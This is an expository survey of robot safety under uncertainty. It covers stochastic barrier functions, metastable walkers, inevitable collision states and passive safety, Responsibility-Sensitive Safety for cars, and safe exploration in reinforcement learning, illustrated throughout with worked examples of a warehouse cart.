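The formula is exact for continuous motion and gives an upper limit for a cart that moves in steps. With μ = 1, x = 10 and σ = 2, it gives e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Almost all of this risk falls in the first few seconds. The chance of hitting the wall shrinks towards zero as the cart gets farther away, so no single ε holds for every safe state. After an hour, however, the cart is 360 metres from the wall and cannot do its job of cleaning it.

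With μ = 0, the formula gives a probability of 1, so a cart that moves only at random eventually hits the wall, although the mean time to reach it is infinite. No single ε holds for all of its safe states either, so the condition in the survival argument is sufficient but not necessary for certain failure.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) states that under unbounded noise no controller can keep a robot in its safe set, because the robot will leave it in finite time with probability 1. This holds in the paper's test of a four-legged robot, where the corridor has an edge on both sides, but it does not hold for every safe set, as the retreating cart shows.

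More general results replace the uniform ε with a condition on the structure of the safe set. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, show that the long-run safety of a random system depends on its *absorbing sets*, which the system has zero probability of leaving once inside. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends this to systems that choose actions. Such a system has a chance of staying in a set forever only if the set contains a smaller one that works as an "attractor".

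Limiting the size of disturbances does not by itself prevent eventual failure. The theorem by Wu and colleagues implies that a robot subject to bounded disturbances is certain to fail eventually if its bounded safe set contains no invariant set.

The weak cart from the previous section has a motor that can move it 3 cm per step against disturbances of up to 5 cm. Suppose it has 1 m to move in along a corridor, and all disturbances between −5 and 5 cm are equally likely. In one step out of ten, on average, the disturbance pushes the cart at least 4 cm towards the wall that was nearer at the start. The motor can undo only 3 cm of that, so the cart ends the step at least 1 cm closer to the wall. Fifty such pushes in a row bring it to the wall from anywhere in the corridor. The probability of such a run is 10⁻⁵⁰, and because this is above zero, the cart is certain to fail eventually. But if it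 always steers towards the middle, its mean time to failure is far longer than the age of the universe.

### A mistaken proof of zero risk

Engineers would like a policy whose probability of failure is exactly zero even under Gaussian noise. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, seemed to provide one for robots that move in continuous time. The robot's motion follows

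dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW,

where f describes how the robot moves by itself, g how its action u changes the motion, and σ how strong the noise is. W is *Brownian motion*, the total of countless tiny, independent pushes. Over t seconds this total follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance t. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Clark adapted the barrier function h to this kind of motion. The policy has to ensure that

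average rate of change of h ≥ −h(x).

This condition resembles the barrier condition for the cart, but uses the average disturbance instead of the worst one. One of Clark's theorems stated that if a robot starts in the safe set and always meets this condition, it stays in the set forever with probability 1.

Clark and Fan (2023) later refuted the theorem in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Their counterexample is a point that moves only by Brownian motion and has to stay at x ≥ 0. With h(x) = x, the average rate of change of h is zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ −x, which is true for every positive x. According to the theorem, the point should never go below zero. But its position at any later time follows a bell curve, and part of that curve lies below zero.

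The cart behaves the same way with its motor switched off. With noise of 2 cm per step, its displacement after 100 steps, or ten seconds, has a standard deviation of 20 cm. If the cart started 10 cm from the wall and could pass through it, it would have a 31% probability of being on the wrong side after ten seconds. It would still have met the condition whenever it was on the right side.

Clark chose a level θ above zero, divided time into intervals in which h was alternately below and above θ, and showed by induction that a certain lower limit on h held in every interval. The flaw is that these intervals may not cover all of time. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any period afterwards, however short. For their example, So and colleagues prove that all the intervals after the first shrink to a single moment, so the induction goes through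 infinitely many of them without getting any further in time.

Five later papers relied on the mistaken guarantee, according to So and colleagues. A second theorem by Clark used the same method of proof for *reciprocal* barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set, as 1/h does. So and colleagues could neither repair that proof nor find a counterexample, but they proved by a different method that reciprocal barrier functions do keep the robot safe with probability 1.

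From this they derived a corrected condition for h:

average rate of change of h − s²/h ≥ −h² α(h),

where s is the strength of the noise in h, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases from there. The new term is s²/h. Near the edge the right-hand side is almost zero, so the policy has to push the robot away from the edge at a rate of about s²/h or more.

So and colleagues also asked how quickly the push has to grow as h shrinks, using pushes of the form c s²/h^p. If p is less than 1 and the noise does not die away, the robot has a positive probability of reaching the edge. If p = 1 and c is at least ½, or if p is greater than 1, it never reaches the edge. Unlimited actions are therefore not enough to guarantee safety, although some researchers had credited them for the safety of reciprocal barriers. For example, a push that grows like 1/√h becomes infinitely strong at the edge,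 but the robot can still reach it.

### Why no motor can provide this

For the cart, noise of 2 cm per step gives a variance of 40 cm² per second. If we treat the motion as continuous, the weakest push that makes a collision impossible is 20/h cm/s when the cart is h cm from the wall. This is 2 cm/s at 10 cm, 200 cm/s at 1 mm, and 2 km/s at a thousandth of a millimetre. A motor with a top speed of 50 cm/s can push this hard only until the cart is 4 mm from the wall. Any closer and the push can't increase, which corresponds to p = 0, so the cart can reach the wall, as it can with any motor that has a top speed.

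Most robots choose their actions at intervals, and for them even an unlimited motor would not remove the risk. The cart's next distance is x + u + w. Gaussian noise has no lower limit, so for any finite u there is a positive probability that w is below −(x + u). In continuous time, an infinitely strong motor could respond while the disturbance was still building up, but a cart that acts ten times a second has to choose u before any of the next interval's disturbance arrives.

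Distance can still make the risk negligible. If the cart aims for 20 cm, its chance of a collision per step is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, or a mean time to a collision of about 400 trillion years. But that figure assumes the noise is Gaussian out to ten standard deviations, which no amount of testing could confirm. Some other disturbance, such as a passing forklift nudging the cart by 20 cm, would happen much sooner.

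### Robots that walk until they fall

Walking robots meet a new disturbance at almost every step, because no floor is perfectly even. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) describes the robots' gait as *metastable*, a term physicists use for states that last a long time but are certain to end. A metastable walker recovers from most disturbances but eventually falls. Byl and Tedrake measure its safety by its *mean first-passage time*, the average number of steps before it falls.

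Their simplest model is a wheel without a rim, whose eight spokes, each one metre long, act as legs as it rolls downhill. The slope averages 8° and varies at random from one step to the next, with a standard deviation of 1.5°. The wheel fails if it is too slow to roll over the next spoke. Byl and Tedrake divided its speed into 250 values and calculated the probability T_ij of going from speed i to speed j in one step. The average number of steps left at speed i, m_i, then satisfies

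m_i = 1 + Σ T_ij m_j,

where the sum runs over all the speeds j at which the wheel is still rolling. The solution was about 643,600 steps, and it hardly depended on the starting speed. The wheel forgets about half of any difference in starting conditions with every step. It also gives little warning of a failure. Most failures were sudden stops from an ordinary speed, with no gradual slowing down beforehand.

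The wheel is certain to fail even though its disturbances are bounded. In the model, the slope never differs from its average by more than 10°, and the steepest uphill step possible is 2°. According to the wheel's equation of motion, one such step stops a wheel rolling at its usual speed.

Byl and Tedrake also simulated a walker with two rigid legs and no motor on a slope of 4°. When the slope varied by 0.5°, the mean first-passage time was about 180,000 steps. For a similar walker with its mass distributed differently, the mean was only about 20 steps. When the variation doubled to 1°, the first walker's mean dropped to a few hundred steps at most.

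Byl and Tedrake then added a motor at the hip and a push from the toe, and let the ground rise or fall at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Using the best policy they found, a walker that could not see the ground ahead took 76 steps on average before falling, compared with 12,000 when it knew the height of the next step. A robot can therefore avoid many falls by sensing a disturbance before it arrives, which the cart in the survival argument cannot do. However, these are simulations of very simple machines, and they note that their grid of states would not scale to more complicated ones.

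### Reading long-run safety from an eigenvalue

The largest eigenvalue, λ, of the matrix of probabilities T_ij with the fallen state left out gives a quick estimate of the mean first-passage time. If λ is close to 1, this time is about 1/(1 − λ). For the rimless wheel, Byl and Tedrake found λ = 0.999998446.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, apply the same idea to robots that learn. They observe that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state, unless the robot can be almost surely safe. Engineers therefore can't use it to compare two policies. The speed at which the probability of survival shrinks is more informative. For large t, the probability of surviving t steps from state x is approximately

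c φ(x) λᵗ.

Here λ measures the safety of the policy as a whole, φ(x) measures how safe it is to start from x, and c is a constant.

For example, a robot might have only two safe states, "far" from a wall and "near" it. From far, it stays far with probability 0.9 and moves near with probability 0.1. From near, it moves far with probability 0.3, stays near with probability 0.35 and hits the wall with probability 0.35. The matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.35) has a largest eigenvalue of 0.95, and φ is 2 for far and 1 for near. In the long run, the probability of survival shrinks by 5% per step from either start, but a robot that started far is twice as likely to have survived. After ten steps, the probability of survival is about 64% from far and 32% from near.

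Jang and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with a robot on a grid of squares. At each step, the robot has a 0.6 probability of moving in the direction its policy chooses, and a 0.1 probability for each of the other four outcomes, which are moving to one of the other three neighbouring squares or staying where it is. It fails if it enters a forbidden square or leaves the map. They plotted the probability of survival from three starting squares. The curves differed at first, but all eventually shrank by the same factor per step.

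The approximation requires a bounded safe set and transition probabilities that vary continuously. It also requires that, after some fixed number of steps, the robot could be in any part of the safe set, wherever it started. Jang and colleagues argue that real robots with some noise usually meet these conditions.

Nobody knows the full transition matrix of a complicated robot, so Jang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate λ and a version of φ that scores each action in each state. They tested the scores on a robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan, where any spill or collision counted as a failure. The training data were 150 successful and 203 failed attempts by a person controlling the arm remotely. A second network, trained to imitate the person, proposed 50 actions at a time, and the arm carried out one chosen by its safety rank.

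The arm did best when it carried out the action ranked tenth. It was then safer and completed the task more often than an arm trained only on the successful attempts. It did worse when it always took the top-ranked action. Jang and colleagues attribute this to actions unlike any in the training data. In one run, the score dropped when the arm gripped the bowl badly, well before the almonds spilled.

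Each setting had only 20 trials, too few to reliably detect a failure rate of one or two per cent. The method also depends on recorded failures. These are easy to collect when the failure is spilling almonds, but engineers cannot gather 203 examples of a robot hitting a person.

### If real disturbances are bounded

Gaussian noise is arguably a mathematical convenience, since no real gust of wind is infinitely strong and a floor can tilt only so far. A robot in an invariant set cannot fail while disturbances stay within their bound, but engineers need to know that bound to guarantee safety.

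Designers cannot establish a bound on the disturbances from a recording alone. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same continuous distribution at every step, there is an even chance that the next hour will bring a larger disturbance than any in the past hour's recording. The same is true of a year's recording and the next year. Mestres and colleagues say that bounds are rarely known in practice, and that robots often estimate their position by methods whose errors have no natural maximum.

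Engineers can sometimes derive a bound from how the machine is built. For instance, a motor's top speed limits how far a faulty command can move an arm in a tenth of a second. Faults of this kind may be most of what can go wrong for an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence, but a cart in a warehouse is also exposed to forklifts, spilled oil and people.

Engineers can allow for such events by choosing a very large bound, but the robot may then have no safe action left. In the aisle with 20 cm of room for the cart, a strong enough motor can guarantee safety against disturbances of up to 10 cm by returning the cart to the middle at every step. No action from any position is safe against disturbances of up to 12 cm, which is six standard deviations of the Gaussian noise above.

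The same difficulty can arise with weaker requirements. Mestres and colleagues simulated the four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide, with safety filters that had to meet a barrier condition with 90% probability at each step. They increased the sideways noise until each filter had no permitted action left. This happened at a standard deviation of 3 cm per step for the most cautious filter, and at between 13 and 21 cm for the others they designed. The filters that prevented more violations generally reached this point at lower noise.

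Another test used a real four-legged robot on a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. A filter that assumed no disturbance repeatedly let the robot slide out of the safe corridor. A filter that used 5,000 steps of measured disturbances kept it inside in four out of five runs.

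## Why can a robot not rule out collisions with moving people?

Unlike the arguments in the previous section, the one in Thierry Fraichard's *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (2014) does not depend on random disturbances. Fraichard, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, sets aside broken hardware, software bugs and faulty perception, and considers only collisions that result from a wrong decision. The robot in this argument carries out every command exactly and knows the exact position of everything around it, but it does not know what people will do next.

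### States that always lead to a collision

An *inevitable collision state* is a state from which every possible future motion of the robot ends in a collision. The definition sets no time limit, so a collision an hour from now counts. The heavy cart that needed 25 cm to stop was in such a state when it was 20 cm from the wall. Fraichard and Asama (2004) introduced the concept in *Inevitable collision states*. If the robot knows how every obstacle will move, all other states form an invariant set.

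Fraichard's main example is a robot in a trash compactor. The robot stands between two plates, one of which moves towards the other at a constant speed. It can only move sideways and must get out before the plates meet. Fraichard uses symbols, but suppose the moving plate is 10 m away and approaches at 1 m/s, the nearest exit is 4 m away, and the robot's top speed is 2 m/s. The plate arrives after 10 seconds and the escape takes 2, so the robot has less than 8 seconds to decide.

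The robot also has to predict far enough ahead to have time to decide and escape. If deciding takes 3 seconds and escaping takes 2, it must predict the plate's motion more than 5 seconds ahead. With a 4-second prediction, it would have only 1 second left to escape after deciding. No fixed decision time or prediction time is right for every situation. A plate moving at 5 m/s would leave no time to decide. If the plate were slow and so wide that the exit was 400 m away, the robot would have to predict more than 200 seconds ahead.

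Checking obstacles one at a time can also lead to a collision. Suppose the compactor's other exit is 6 m to the robot's right, and a second plate arrives 2 seconds after the first. The second plate covers everything from 14 m to the left of the robot to 2 m to its right. To escape the first plate alone, the robot can wait almost 8 seconds and go left. To escape the second alone, it can wait almost 11 seconds and go right. To escape both, it can wait almost 7 seconds and go right. If it waits 7.5 seconds, it will be hit whichever way it goes. If it goes right, the first plate arrives before it has covered 6 m. If it goes left, it escapes the first plate, but the second arrives before it has covered 14 m.

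Many robots have worked among people without meeting these requirements. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) examined the methods used by several museum tour guide robots and an automated wheelchair tested in a German railway station. The tour guides treated moving people as stationary, and the wheelchair ignored predicted collisions beyond a certain time. None had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that this was only because people avoided the robots, and that the robots might have hit someone in a crowd of blind people. Nobody tested the conjecture, but if it is right, a lack of collisions in a museum is weak evidence that a robot can avoid people by itself.

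### Predicting people

A robot can sometimes guarantee absolute safety if it knows the future motion of every obstacle, and Fraichard cites methods that do so. But it can only predict how people will move. If it predicts one path for each person, the guarantee no longer holds once someone leaves their predicted path.

The robot could instead allow for every motion a person is capable of, which Fraichard calls a *conservative* model. Someone who walks at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 1.5 m of their starting point after one second, and within 90 m after a minute. Unless a wall or fence keeps people out, this region eventually covers everywhere the robot can go. Every trajectory then enters the region at some point, so every state counts as an inevitable collision state, even standing still in a corner. A navigation method that permits only safe states would therefore reject every state.

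A *probabilistic* model gives each possible position of the person a probability. Fraichard points out that the robot can then only minimise the risk of a collision. Engineers can calibrate the predictions on recordings of pedestrians, but a collision remains possible. The predictions also become less informative over time. Fraichard notes that a conservative model eventually places an obstacle everywhere, while a probabilistic one eventually places it nowhere. For example, if a person is equally likely to be anywhere in an area of 100 m², the probability that they are on a particular quarter of a square metre is 0.25%. If the area grows to 10,000 m², this probability falls to 0.0025%, even though the person is still in the area.

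*Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) concludes that absolute safety cannot be guaranteed among people. The growing region of places a person might reach does not fully prove this, because it shows only that no trajectory fixed in advance avoids all of those places. A robot can also watch people and react, as it does in the Hamilton–Jacobi game. For example, a robot twice as fast as the only person in a large empty hall could dodge that person forever, even though the conservative model classes all the robot's states as inevitable collision states. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* also reports that permanent safety is not possible in general, but achieves it in two special cases.

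A robot cannot rule out collisions if people can surround it or reach it faster than it can get away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in by traffic. They point out that every highway with more than two lanes leads to such situations, so a car could avoid them only by staying in the car park.

### Being at rest when a collision happens

Fraichard argues for a weaker guarantee, on the principle "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Under *passive safety*, the robot is guaranteed to be at rest if a collision occurs. It must therefore avoid *braking inevitable collision states*, in which it would collide before stopping no matter how it braked. The robot then only needs to predict people's motion until it has stopped, so it can allow for everything they might do. A slow robot may need half a second to brake, and a walking person can cover only 75 cm in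 that time. Fraichard cites a navigation method with a proof of passive safety for a robot that has a limited field of view and does not know how anything around it will move.

Suppose a robot drives at s = 1 m/s towards a person who may walk towards it at up to V = 1.5 m/s. It takes ε = 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at b = 2 m/s². During the reaction time, the robot covers 0.2 m and the person 0.3 m. Braking takes another 0.5 seconds, in which the robot covers 0.25 m and the person 0.75 m. The two must therefore be more than 1.5 m apart when the reaction time begins. In general, the distance must exceed

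s²/(2b) + Vs/b + ε(s + V).

The person's walking accounts for 1.05 m of the 1.5 m. When a person is 60 cm away, the robot may drive no faster than about 0.3 m/s, and at 30 cm it has to stand still, so a passively safe robot would hardly move in a dense crowd.

Slow sensors have the same effect as slow reactions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested a safety filter for a simulated car among pedestrians who could move 1 m in any direction every half second. Each extra half second of sensor delay meant a pedestrian could be another metre closer than the sensors showed, so the filter had to brake earlier.

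*Passive friendly safety* also requires that the other party had enough time to stop or avoid the collision. It assumes they can see the robot and do not want to hit it. If a person takes τ seconds to react and then decelerates at b_o, the robot must leave an extra distance of V²/(2b_o) + τV. If they take half a second to react and another second to stop, this adds 1.5 m, which doubles the required distance to 3 m.

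If every moving object were passively safe, there would be no collisions, because a collision requires at least one object to be moving. Fraichard considers it reasonable to assume that people also try to avoid collisions, but people are not always looking and cannot always stop in time.

### What the formal proofs cover

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) proved both properties with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their robot drives forward along arcs. Obstacles may change speed and direction instantly, any number of times, as long as their speed never exceeds V.

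The proof of passive safety shows that while the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle always exceeds s²/(2b) + Vs/b, the room it needs to brake. Here s is the robot's speed, b is its braking power and V is the obstacle's maximum speed. The proof is symbolic, so it holds for all values of speed, braking power and reaction time. The proof of passive friendly safety also shows that the robot leaves an obstacle enough space to stop without steering.

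They then extended the passive safety proof to robots with inaccurate sensors and brakes. For the robot above, their formulas give the following distances, with one change at a time:

| Change | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.50 m |
| Measured position is wrong by up to 10 cm | 1.60 m |
| Measured speed is wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 1.65 m |
| Robot may speed up at 1 m/s² during the reaction time | 1.78 m |
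| Brakes may deliver only half their power | 2.50 m |

If engineers use a bound on these errors that holds only with a certain probability, the guarantee also holds only with some probability.

Mitsch and colleagues derive a monitor from the model to catch cases where the model is wrong. The monitor checks the robot's measurements and decisions while it drives, and triggers a stop if they do not fit the model. The stop may come too late. If a person 1.5 m away suddenly runs at the robot at 4 m/s, they collide after 0.3 seconds, while the robot is still moving.

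Tests on real robots also show that a robot can behave differently from its model. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a robot's path. The robot avoided them every time, but its learned barrier function briefly became negative. Possible causes include wheel slip and late, noisy estimates of the pedestrians' positions. A 5 cm margin on the sizes of the robot and the pedestrians allowed for such errors. Ten trials provide little evidence about rare failures, since a robot with a 10% chance of hitting someone in each trial would still have a 35% chance of completing all ten without a collision.

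A robot can sometimes avoid people without stopping. In a test reported in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026), a real robot passed six pedestrians who made no effort to cooperate, without hitting anyone or stopping.

### When stopping does not help

A robot that stands still in Fraichard's compactor until the plate crushes it counts as passively safe, because it is at rest when the collision happens. People can also walk into a stopped robot. In *TASC* (2026), simulated pedestrians regularly did this because they did not give way to the robot. With ten pedestrians, the collision rate was 17.4%. *TASC* attributes this rate partly to the pedestrian model and partly to training that discouraged waiting. It considers a temporary stop the safer failure among real people.

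A robot may also endanger people by where it stops. If it stops just around a blind corner, a cyclist may have no room to brake. Passive friendly safety prevents this as long as the engineers' assumptions about the cyclist's speed and reactions are right. But neither guarantee prevents a robot from blocking a doorway in a fire. If a robot stopped between a person and the compactor's only exit, it could satisfy both guarantees while the plate crushed the person.

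Some robots cannot simply stop. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, and a drone has to keep flying.

For light robots, passive safety may be stricter than necessary. *Tangles* (2025), a study of collisions between people and robots, calls such collisions inevitable in crowded spaces. It notes that a small cleaning robot can detect people and objects by gently bumping into them, then move away.

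### Never causing a collision

Passive safety is too strict for ordinary traffic. For example, suppose a car on a two-way road drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². An oncoming car at the same speed might swerve into its lane, so the formula above requires 95 m between them, and the first car would have to stop whenever another approached.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) as an alternative. RSS guarantees that the car will never cause a collision, although it may still be in one. It is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way if others do not give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a collision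 if you can without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a car and the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max, its hardest assumed braking. The rear car speeds up at a for its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the distance is about 40 m.

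When the distance falls below d, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after the response time until the distance is safe again, as the formula assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car in front if the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. They add similar rules for sideways movement and prove that no cars would collide if they all complied.

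The compactor with two plates shows that checking objects one at a time is unsafe in general. RSS can check other cars this way because its definitions never give a car conflicting duties. A car has to brake for the car in front, but it doesn't have to speed up for the car behind. It can therefore work out the highest acceleration that each nearby car allows and obey the lowest of these limits. If it also had to make room for a car approaching fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at once.

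The guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If b_max is too low, the front car may brake harder than assumed, and the guarantee no longer holds. If b_max is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car in front as stationary, and the distance in the example rises to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

RSS also relies on *reasonable* assumptions about people the car cannot see. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that an RSS car must assume a reasonable and foreseeable worst case for pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. If a child runs out faster than the car assumed, the car may hit the child without having caused the collision as RSS defines it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports this approach and describes related methods that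 predict everywhere other road users could reach, but leave out behaviour that would make those road users solely responsible for an accident.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives the most detailed criticism and shows that the distance formula can miss collisions that happen while both cars are still braking. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s when the front car starts to brake at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for half a second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a distance of zero because the rear car needs less room to stop, but the gap shrinks by 1 m before the rear car becomes the slower of the two. The original proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. The paper gives a corrected formula.

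Koopman and colleagues' other objections are harder to answer. Braking power depends on the road surface, slope, curves, tyres and brake temperature, and a car cannot determine all of these for itself, let alone for the car in front. Conditions may also change during braking. If the front car in the 40 m example stops on dry road while the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², the safe distance is about 206 m. They doubt that people would want a car that always kept the distance needed for an icy hill.

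*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) instead argues that nobody can derive the logical consequences of RSS's rules, because RSS gives equations of motion but does not state the rules in formal logic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions, but the proof covers only motion along the road, not sideways movement.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, each with its own strict limits. Within one set, engineers may be able to prove that the car is safe. But the car may misidentify which set it is in, and Koopman and colleagues treat that risk probabilistically.

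## Can a robot learn what is dangerous without taking risks?

A robot that learns by trial and error may not know which of its actions are dangerous. Suppose the cart is learning its way around a warehouse and comes to a dark strip across the floor. Driving over the strip would shorten every trip. The strip could be black paint, or it could be a gap at the edge of a loading dock, in which case the cart would fall in and break. The cart's sensors give the same readings in both cases, so it can't tell which it is facing until it drives onto the strip.

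Let p be the probability that the cart ever tries the strip in the painted warehouse. Its observations up to that moment are the same in the other warehouse, so the probability that it tries the strip there and breaks is also p. A cart that runs no risk in the second warehouse must have p = 0, which means it never uses the shortcut in the first one either. Trying the strip only rarely doesn't help much, because a cart that tries it with a probability of 1% each day has a 97% chance of trying it at least once in a year.

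This argument holds even without random disturbances or a continuous state space, but it assumes that the cart gets no warning. A floor plan, a better sensor or a warehouse worker could show which warehouse the cart is in, and the engineers may already know that the building has no loading dock. Without such information, the cart has to avoid the strip forever or accept some risk. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls it "an impossible task" to visit only safe states with no prior knowledge of what makes a state safe.

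### Safe, critical and supercritical states

*Safe exploration for reinforcement learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) gave early definitions of danger for learning robots. A step from one state to the next is *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold that the engineers choose. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal step never occurs. In a *critical* state, a wrong action could be fatal or lead to a supercritical state, but the robot can still avoid both. The remaining states are *safe*. The heavy cart that needs 25 cm to stop is in a supercritical state 20 cm from the wall, a critical state at 26 cm, where it has to brake at once, and a safe state at 2 m.

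Hans and colleagues combined these labels with a safety function, which estimates how safe a state is, and a backup policy, which leads the system from a critical state back to a safe one. They tested the method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine.

The labels work poorly when disturbances have no maximum size. Under Gaussian noise, no policy can guarantee that the cart never hits the wall, so every state is supercritical. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) also points out that the safety function relies on the best current estimate of the transition probabilities and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. A robot would treat an action it has tried twice without harm the same as one it has tried a thousand times without harm.

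### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to get home. Most exploration algorithms assume that the robot can reach any state from any other, so that it can undo every mistake. A crashed helicopter can't. They therefore require that the robot be able to return to its home state with a probability of at least δ whenever someone recalls it. Formally, an outbound policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

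E_β E_{π_o}[ Pr(the robot gets from S_T back to s₀ under π_r) ] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the home state, T is the random time of the recall, and S_T is the robot's state at that time. The inner average is over chance events on the way out. The outer average, E_β, is over the possible transition probabilities, which the engineers don't know, weighted by their belief β.

This definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states would not be enough. Suppose an action strands the robot 10% of the time. A robot that takes it once has a 90% chance of getting home, but one that takes it ten times has only a 35% chance. The definition also requires one return policy that works well across all possible worlds. If the way home is the upper path in one world and the lower path in another, a robot that can't tell which world it is in may get lost, even though a route exists in both.

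Averaging the possible worlds into one can hide the danger. Imagine that the only way home is through a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged world, the door has a 50% chance of opening on each attempt, so a robot that keeps trying will eventually get through. But the robot actually has a 50% chance of never getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that is easy to check. It takes the chance of getting home in the averaged world and subtracts a penalty for every uncertain step, which gives a lower limit on the true chance. The robot first computes the best return policy under this condition, then the most informative outbound policy that keeps the lower limit above δ.

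The policy is then provably δ-safe, but the method may reject other safe policies. In one test map, the robot had an 80% chance of getting home after a certain move, but the method allowed the move only when δ was 0.6 or less because it counted the 20% risk twice.

Their main experiment simulated a rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, based on satellite height data. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. In 15,000 steps, it reduced the uncertainty of its height map by the following amounts:

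| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 98% requirement in the averaged world, without the penalty, did just as badly. No policy could meet a requirement of 100%.

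This definition counts a robot as safe even if it runs over someone's foot, as long as it can still drive home. The method does allow engineers to also limit the robot's chance of entering harmful states. Pecka and his colleagues rejected the requirement that a robot be able to return because it rules out tasks with a step that the robot can't undo.

### Judging a place by its neighbours

A robot can learn that a place is safe without going there if it knows how quickly safety can change from one place to the next. Suppose the robot measures a safety margin of 0.5 where it stands, with zero as the limit, and the margin changes by at most 2 per metre. The margin cannot reach zero in less than 25 cm, so everything within that distance is safe. The robot can then move 20 cm and measure again. If the margin there is 0.6, everything within 30 cm of the new position is safe. If it is 0.1, the new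 measurement guarantees safety only within 5 cm.

This is the Lipschitz argument that engineers use to extend a proof from checked states to their neighbours. In the rule that Turchetta and colleagues use, a state s is safe if some state s′ already known to be safe satisfies

l(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is a lower limit on the margin at s′, d is the distance between the states, L is the Lipschitz constant (2 per metre in the example), and h is the safety threshold. If the measurement above could be wrong by 0.1, the robot would use l = 0.4, and the 25 cm would shrink to 20 cm.

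The algorithm also requires that the robot be able to reach the new state and return from it without leaving the safe area. It provably explores everything the robot can safely reach, with high probability and without entering an unsafe state. It needs a safe starting area and exact knowledge of where each action leads. The robot never visits a safe area that it could reach only by crossing dangerous ground.

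The same idea works for tuning a robot's controller. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) presents a method that tries only controller settings that earlier results indicate are safe. The method is proven to stay safe with a stated probability, provided that safety changes smoothly with the settings.

Assuming smoothness is a use of prior knowledge, because it rules out worlds with a sudden drop just ahead. If the margin in the example can really change by 5 per metre, a robot that moves 25 cm may end up with a margin of −0.75. At the edge of a loading dock, the margin drops all at once, so no finite L is large enough.

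Tuning methods of this kind usually describe smoothness with a *norm*, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Engineers have to supply an upper bound on this norm. According to *PACSBO* (2024), a bound that is too low may lead to unsafe trials, while one that is too high makes the robot overly cautious. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that all earlier implementations of one widely used family of methods had apparently replaced the theoretical error bounds with rules of thumb, typically a constant such as 2, and so lost their guarantees. The paper also cites numerical experiments in which an invalid norm bound caused significant safety violations.

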